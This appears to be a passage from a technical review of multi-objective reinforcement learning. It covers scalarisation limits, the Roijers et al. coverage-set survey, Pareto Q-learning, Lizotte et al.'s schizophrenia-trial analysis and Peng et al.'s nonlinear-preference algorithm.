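In *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Reward Functions for Randomized Controlled Trial Analysis* (2010), Lizotte, Bowling and Murphy applied the idea to medical trials in which patients receive a series of randomly chosen treatments. Some patients care most about relieving symptoms and others about avoiding side effects. The researchers analysing the data don't know which, but they can still work out the best treatments for every possible trade-off.

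Lizotte and colleagues first found a faster way to average over next states when there are two objectives. They store the weights at which the best choice changes, and the values at those weights. In the example with the door, the best choice changes at 0.5 in room X and at 0.6 in room Y. The average over both rooms is determined by its values at 0, 0.5, 0.6 and 1, because it follows a straight line from each of these weights to the next. If two next states have 100 vectors each, Barrett and Narayanan's method forms 10,000 sums, while this one needs about 200 values.

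Trials record measurements such as symptom scores for a limited number of patients, so the method has to generalize to other patients. Lizotte and colleagues do this with linear regression, which predicts an outcome as a weighted sum of observed outcomes. Because some of the weights can be negative, the estimated values can lose the convex shape that the hull method relies on, but storing the points of change still works. On 1,000 simulated datasets, each with 1,290 patients, three stages and three treatments, the first-stage calculation took at most 7 seconds. The typical result had 3,160 points of change, compared with a theoretical maximum of about 15 million.

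In *Linear Fitted-Q Iteration with Multiple Reward Functions*, Lizotte, Bowling and Murphy (2012) extended the method to three rewards and applied it to data from CATIE, an 18-month trial of drugs for schizophrenia. They showed the range of weights for which each drug is best, so patients do not have to state their own. A poster for the earlier paper, *Efficient RL with Multiple Reward Functions for Randomized Clinical Trial Analysis*, gives the example of recommending treatment 9 to a patient who would give up as much as 7 points of symptom reduction for 1 point of better functioning.

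When the rewards were symptom control and avoiding weight gain, olanzapine was the best first drug for patients who cared only about symptoms, and ziprasidone for those who cared only about avoiding weight gain. If the first drug had failed to control symptoms, clozapine was the best next choice except for patients who strongly preferred to avoid weight gain. Perphenazine and quetiapine were never the best first drug for any weighting of the two rewards or any level of symptoms. When quality of life was added as a third reward, every drug was the best first choice for some weighting and level of symptoms. The analysis did not correct for missing data or measure the uncertainty of its recommendations, so it illustrates the method and is not a guide to treatment.

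Exact calculation also helps when rewards are badly scaled. When Lizotte and colleagues multiplied the weight-gain reward by 50, risperidone was still best for some weights, but in a range so narrow that a grid search could have missed it.

### What linear weights cannot find

Lizotte and colleagues called a treatment "dominated" if no weights make it best, and suggested using this information to decide which drugs should generally be available. This test rules out more options than Pareto dominance does. It would exclude location 4 in the maze, which is the right choice for a guinea pig that needs 0.4 units of carrot and otherwise wants as much hay as possible. That preference has a threshold, like those of Gábor and colleagues, and no weighted sum can express it.

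Linear weights can miss much more than this. Suppose the maze had only three stashes, worth (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.4, 0.4). The third is the only balanced meal, and neither of the others dominates it. But one of the others always scores at least 0.5, so the balanced meal is never best. A Pareto front that bends inward like this is called concave, and linear weights find only its two ends. (Switching at random between the ends would give a better balance on average, but never a balanced meal on any one run.)

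In *On the limitations of scalarisation for multi-objective reinforcement learning of Pareto fronts*, Vamplew, Yearwood and colleagues (2008) argued that scalarisation has a fundamental limitation and that learning systems should instead aim to approximate the whole Pareto front. They also introduced three benchmark problems with known fronts, so researchers can check how much of the front a method finds.

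Shah and Jeewa (2025), in *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL*, ran such a check on a concave version of Deep Sea Treasure, a standard test problem by Vamplew and colleagues. A submarine can reach any of ten treasures. The more distant ones are worth more, but each step carries a penalty of 1. Shah and Jeewa trained a separate Q-learner for each of 11 sets of weights, once with linear scalarization and once with the Tchebycheff function. They compared the results with those of Pareto Q-learning, a 2014 method that learns a whole set of undominated vectors in one run.

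| Method | Solutions found | Hypervolume |
|---|---|---|
| Linear weights | 2 | 777.7 |
| Tchebycheff function | 3 | 779.3 |
| Pareto Q-learning | 9 | 801.8 |
| Reference front | 10 | 801.8 |

Linear weights found only the nearest and the most distant treasure, as the theory predicts, and a finer grid of weights would not have found more. Hypervolume, a common measure of quality, barely reflects this failure. It measures the area that the solutions dominate, down to a fixed reference point, and the two extreme treasures alone cover 97% of that area.

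Pareto Q-learning missed a solution worth (6.78, −7.46) after discounting. This is no real loss, because in the standard layout a treasure of 16 that is nine steps away is worth (6.89, −6.13), which is better on both objectives.

The Tchebycheff function can favour points on a concave front, but the learner that used it found some solutions during training and then lost them. Shah and Jeewa suspect this happened because scalarization functions favour certain regions of the front. Another likely reason is that the Bellman equation does not hold for this function.

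In Four-Room, a larger problem with three objectives and an unknown front, linear weights did better than the Tchebycheff function, with a hypervolume of 71.4 against 49. The results table lists 12 solutions for linear weights and 9 for the Tchebycheff function, while the text gives 14 and 11. Either way, most of the 64 sets of weights led to no new solution. Shah and Jeewa recommend methods that learn many policies in a single run, but they could not test Pareto Q-learning on Four-Room because the problem has too many states and actions for its tables.

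## The 2013 survey: which problems need which kind of solution

By 2013 researchers had methods for weighted sums, ranked criteria and whole Pareto fronts, but they often didn't state in their papers which problems called for which method. Roijers and colleagues tried to sort this out in their survey, starting with the more basic question of whether anyone needs multi-objective methods at all.

### The reward hypothesis

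Richard Sutton, one of the founders of modern reinforcement learning, had proposed the reward hypothesis, which holds that every goal or purpose amounts to maximizing the expected sum of a single reward signal. The hypothesis allows for people who want several things at once, but it implies that their problem can always be converted into an ordinary MDP.

Roijers and colleagues split this conversion into choosing a scalarization function and then constructing an ordinary MDP in which the expected return of every policy equals its scalarized value. They describe three scenarios in which one of these steps causes trouble.

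In the unknown weights scenario, the first step is impossible during planning. The survey's example is a public transport system that should keep both travel times and pollution low. Economists can put a price on commuters' lost time, but the operator pays for pollution with credits whose market price keeps changing. Replanning a complex network every day may take too long. The operator can instead compute a set of policies in advance that includes an optimal one for every possible price, then each morning look up the one that fits the current price.

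In the decision support scenario, nobody can state the function. For example, a new train line may spoil a view, and council members may disagree about how much that matters. An economist could estimate the loss from house prices, but people find it much easier to choose among real alternatives than to weigh hypothetical trade-offs. The algorithm therefore removes only the policies that no preference would favour, and people choose from the rest.

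In the known weights scenario, the user can state the scalarization function, but it is nonlinear. The scalarized rewards then no longer sum to the scalarized return, as in the Tchebycheff example. Adding the reward history to the state can restore this property, so conversion to a single-objective problem is possible, but it is undesirable because it may create too many states to handle.

The first two scenarios do not refute the hypothesis, because the single number may exist but be unavailable when the agent has to learn. In another paper, *Why Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning?*, Roijers, Whiteson and colleagues accept that the utility a user gets from a policy is a single number. They deny only that one can always reduce the problem to that number before learning starts.

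Some practical evidence supports them. Engineers usually adjust a single reward by hand until the agent behaves acceptably, but Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues warn in *A practical guide to multi-objective reinforcement learning and planning* (2021) that the result can be far from the best available behaviour. They compare two studies of a wet clutch, which has to engage quickly and smoothly. The first study got acceptable results with one combined reward, and the second found some better policies by trying several scalarization functions.

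The argument has continued. *Monte Carlo Tree Search Algorithms for Risk-Aware and Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022) cites "Scalar reward is not enough", a 2021 response by Vamplew, Roijers, Dazeley and others to Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton.

### Starting from the user

Many earlier papers assumed that the Pareto front was the solution. Roijers and colleagues call this the axiomatic approach and cite a 2013 survey by Liu, Xu and Hu as an example. In their own utility-based approach, they assume that somebody will eventually choose one policy by applying a scalarization function, even if only in their head. The solution is then any set of policies guaranteed to include a best one for that person.

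Such a set, called a coverage set, contains at least one best policy for every scalarization function the user might have, and it can leave out policies that only ever tie for best. Suppose preferences are linear and three policies have values (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.5, 0.5). The third policy is best only when the weights are equal, and then it ties with the other two, so the first two are enough to form a coverage set.

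The required size of the set depends on what is known about the user's preferences. If they are linear, a convex coverage set is enough. If the user's scalarization function could be any monotonically increasing one (one that never falls when an objective improves and none worsens), the user may need a Pareto coverage set, with one policy for each value vector on the Pareto front. In general, none of these vectors can be safely discarded, because each is best under some Tchebycheff function.

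Extra knowledge about the user's preferences can shrink the set again. For example, users who prefer a more equal split of the same total would choose (4, 6) over (9, 1), although neither Pareto-dominates the other.

### Six cases

The survey classifies problems by whether the user needs one policy or several, whether the preferences are linear, and whether the policies may randomize. The known weights scenario calls for one policy, and the other two call for several.

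| Case | Policies needed | Scalarization | Randomizing | Solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One | Linear | Makes no difference | One deterministic stationary policy |
| 2 | Several | Linear | Makes no difference | Convex coverage set of deterministic stationary policies |
| 3 | One | Monotonically increasing | Forbidden | One deterministic non-stationary policy |
| 4 | One | Monotonically increasing | Allowed | One mixture of two or more deterministic stationary policies |
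| 5 | Several | Monotonically increasing | Forbidden | Pareto coverage set of deterministic non-stationary policies |
| 6 | Several | Monotonically increasing | Allowed | Convex coverage set of deterministic stationary policies |

Cases 1 and 2 are simple because fixed weights turn the problem into an ordinary MDP, where a deterministic stationary policy is always good enough.

Nonlinear preferences are different, as an example adapted from White shows. There is one state and three actions, with rewards (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1). With a discount factor of 0.9, the values are:

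| Policy | Value |
|---|---|
| Always the first action | (30, 0) |
| Always the second action | (0, 30) |
| Always the third action | (10, 10) |
| Alternate the first and second | (15.8, 14.2) |

A deterministic stationary policy has to repeat one action forever, and none of the three such policies dominates another. Alternating between the first two actions is better on both objectives than always taking the third. The first action gives a reward of 3 on one objective at every other step, for a discounted total of 3/(1 − 0.81) = 15.8. The second gives the same reward on the other objective one step later, so its total is 0.9 times as large. Alternating is better than the third policy whenever the discount factor is above 0.5, so cases 3 and 5 have to include non-stationary policies.

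An agent that may randomize can use a simpler option, a mixture policy, which draws one of several deterministic policies at the start and then sticks to it. Here, choosing between the first two policies with equal probability gives (15, 15) on average, which also beats (10, 10).

This is also why location 4 in Barrett and Narayanan's maze is unnecessary if only averages matter. A suitable mixture of locations 1 and 3 gives a better average.

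### When the Pareto front is necessary

The maze result holds in general. Plot the policies of a convex coverage set as points and connect the neighbours. Mixing two neighbours gives any point on the line between them. (They do have to be neighbours: an equal mixture of locations 1 and 2 gives (0.5, 0.5), which is worse than location 3.)

No policy can lie beyond these lines. If one did, it would beat everything in the set for some linear weights. But some deterministic stationary policy is optimal for those weights, and the set contains one that scores as high. So for every policy there is a mixture at least as good on all objectives, and every monotonically increasing function scores that mixture at least as high.

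From this, Roijers and colleagues derived their main observation, that only case 5 requires a Pareto coverage set. Case 3 allows the same policies, but the user needs just one of them. In the remaining cases, a convex coverage set is enough. They believed that nobody had stated this explicitly before, although Wakuta had proved the result for case 6 in 1999, using policies that randomize at every step.

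A convex coverage set can be much smaller than a Pareto coverage set. In White's example, the convex coverage set has two policies, while a Pareto coverage set is infinite because the two components of the value sum to 30 for any sequence that uses only the first two actions, so no such sequence dominates another.

### Averages and single outcomes

The observation depends on how the user judges uncertain results. All the calculations so far average the outcomes first and then apply the scalarization function, which the survey calls the scalarization of the expected return. The alternative, the expected scalarized return, applies the function to each outcome first and then averages the results. The two agree for linear functions but not for others.

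In the survey's example, the function multiplies the two objectives together. One action leads with equal chance to a state that pays (3, 0) or to one that pays (0, 3). The other always leads to a state that pays (1, 1). Counting a single payment without discounting:

| Action | Average payment | Score of the average | Average of the scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble | (1.5, 1.5) | 2.25 | 0 |
| Certain | (1, 1) | 1 | 1 |

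Averaging returns before scoring them makes sense if the same user runs the policy many times and the returns accumulate, while scoring each return first makes sense if every run has to be good in itself. Hayes and colleagues compare two commuters. One has a flexible employer, so arriving early on some days makes up for arriving late on others. The other has to pay a fine for every late arrival, so a good average doesn't help.

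The distinction also matters for the reward hypothesis. When the user averages first, (3, 0) and (0, 3) each score 0 on their own, but an equal chance of the two scores 2.25 and beats a certain (1, 1). No single reward can reproduce this ranking, because the expected reward of a gamble is never higher than the reward of its best outcome. This is a stronger objection than any of the three scenarios, at least if one looks at a single run. When the user scores each outcome first, a single reward is enough, because the agent can keep track of what it has collected and receive the score as a reward at the end. The result is an ordinary MDP with many more states.

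Medical treatment is the survey's main example of a case where mixtures are wrong. Suppose a policy gives one patient strong relief with severe side effects, and the next patient little relief with mild side effects. The average over patients may look excellent, but each of them would probably object. Roijers and colleagues also consider it potentially unethical to choose a treatment by tossing a coin. They recommend the expected scalarized return for work like that of Lizotte and colleagues, because each patient goes through treatment once.

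Under that criterion, the main observation no longer holds. A mixture's score is the average of its members' scores, so it can't be higher than the best member's score. The guinea pig that wants hay but needs 0.4 units of carrot should go to location 4 if it needs the carrot on every run, because mixing locations 1 and 3 sometimes leaves it with none. Location 4 is not in the convex coverage set, so that set is too small even for an agent that may randomize.

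Memory of past rewards also becomes more important. Suppose the score is the smaller of two totals, and the agent must choose between rewards of (4, 4) and (0, 5). If it has already collected (3, 3), the first choice gives a score of 7 and the second gives 3. If it has collected (5, 0), the scores are 4 and 5, so the second choice is better.

### The gaps, and Pareto Q-learning

When Roijers and colleagues sorted the existing learning methods, they found that researchers had mostly studied case 1, which needs no special method. They also named several gaps:

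- Apart from Lizotte and colleagues, hardly anyone had agents learn a model of the environment first. With a model, an agent can compute a whole coverage set without gathering more experience.
- Most work involved two or three objectives, while a jet engine controller can have eight. The number of undominated policies typically grows exponentially with the number of objectives.
- No method used value estimates, as Q-learning does, to learn a set of policies for case 5.
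- They knew of no work on multi-objective MDPs that used the expected scalarized return.

*Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning using Sets of Pareto Dominating Policies* (Van Moffaert and Nowé, 2014) introduced Pareto Q-learning, a method for case 5 based on White's equations. Ordinary Q-learning moves an old estimate towards a new one. When each estimate is a set of vectors, it is unclear which old vector should move towards which new one, especially as vectors appear and disappear during learning.

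Pareto Q-learning avoids the matching problem by storing each action's average immediate reward separately from the set of undominated vectors available from the next state. It adds the reward to each vector only when the action's full set is needed. For example, suppose an action gives a reward of (0.2, 0) and leads to a state whose undominated vectors are (0.9, 0.5), (2.0, 0.4) and (0, 0.6). Without discounting, the action's set is (1.1, 0.5), (2.2, 0.4) and (0.2, 0.6). If transitions are random, the method keeps separate records for each next state and weights them by how often that state has occurred.

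The agent also needs a way to carry out the policy the user picks. If the user picks (2.2, 0.4), the agent takes the corresponding action, subtracts the expected reward of (0.2, 0), and then looks for an option worth the remaining (2.0, 0.4). Without such a target, it could choose an undominated action at every step and still end up with a dominated policy.

In the original test on Deep Sea Treasure, Pareto Q-learning was slower at first than learners with fixed weights, but its best version eventually found all ten policies on the front. Van Moffaert and Nowé argued informally that the method converges but did not prove it. The method is for tasks that end, stores everything in tables, and keeps sets that grow with the Pareto front. Hayes and colleagues reported in 2021 that methods of this kind were still restricted to tables, apart from an initial attempt to combine them with deep learning.

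### Later work on the survey's questions

The guide by Hayes and colleagues keeps the six cases and adds three scenarios. In one, the agent asks about the user's preferences while it learns. In another, the preferences change over time. In the third, the user reviews the chosen policy before running it and may revise the problem. For example, a city might find that its traffic policy causes high pollution around a school and add pollution near schools as a separate objective.

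Roijers and colleagues also gave further reasons not to start from the Pareto front. Finding it can take an impractical amount of computation, and much of that effort may go into policies that the particular user would never want. They found little reinforcement learning research on the expected scalarized return, and noted that nobody had yet defined a coverage set for it.

Methods for this criterion did appear, but without guarantees of how close they come to the optimum. In *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Preferences*, Peng, Tian and Fain (2025) provided what they believe is the first such guarantee. Their introductory example is a robot taxi that serves two neighbourhoods and has time for three moves. It can complete three rides in the first neighbourhood, two in the second, or one in each. The last option has the highest geometric mean, but no weighted sum makes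 it the best. To complete one ride in each, the taxi has to serve the first neighbourhood once and then leave, so its action in the same place must depend on what it has already done.

Their solution is a Bellman equation that includes the rewards collected so far, c, and the number of steps left, t:

V(s, c, t) = max Σ T(s, a, s′) V(s′, c + γᴺ⁻ᵗ R(s, a), t − 1), summed over next states s′, with the maximum over actions a

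Here N is the total number of steps. When no steps are left, V is the scalarization function applied to c. Since c can take a huge number of values, the algorithm rounds each total down to a multiple of a fixed increment. If the scalarization function is smooth enough, a small enough increment guarantees a result within any chosen distance of the optimum. The guarantee doesn't cover hard cut-offs like the guinea pig's 0.4 units of carrot, because a tiny rounding error can change the score completely.

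The running time grows polynomially with the number of states and actions but exponentially with the number of objectives. With 100 steps and totals rounded to whole numbers, there are about 10,000 combinations of totals for two objectives and 10 billion for five.

Peng and colleagues tested the algorithm in 22 settings of two grid games, with much coarser rounding than the guarantee requires. It beat all four alternatives in 19 of them. With five groups of taxi passengers and the geometric mean as the score, it reached 2.31, compared with 1.18 for the best alternative. In the other three settings, it lost to methods that switch between single-objective policies at fixed intervals. Its largest loss, 3.00 against 4.07, came with two groups and the worse-served group's total as the score. An optimal policy could not lose on average, so the rounding was probably too coarse there.

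The algorithm needs a known model, and the test games had no random transitions. Peng and colleagues describe a version that learns the model, with a similar guarantee, but did not test it. Random rewards and large numbers of objectives remain open problems. The algorithm finds one policy for one known function, so a user whose preferences are still unknown would have to run it again for each candidate function.
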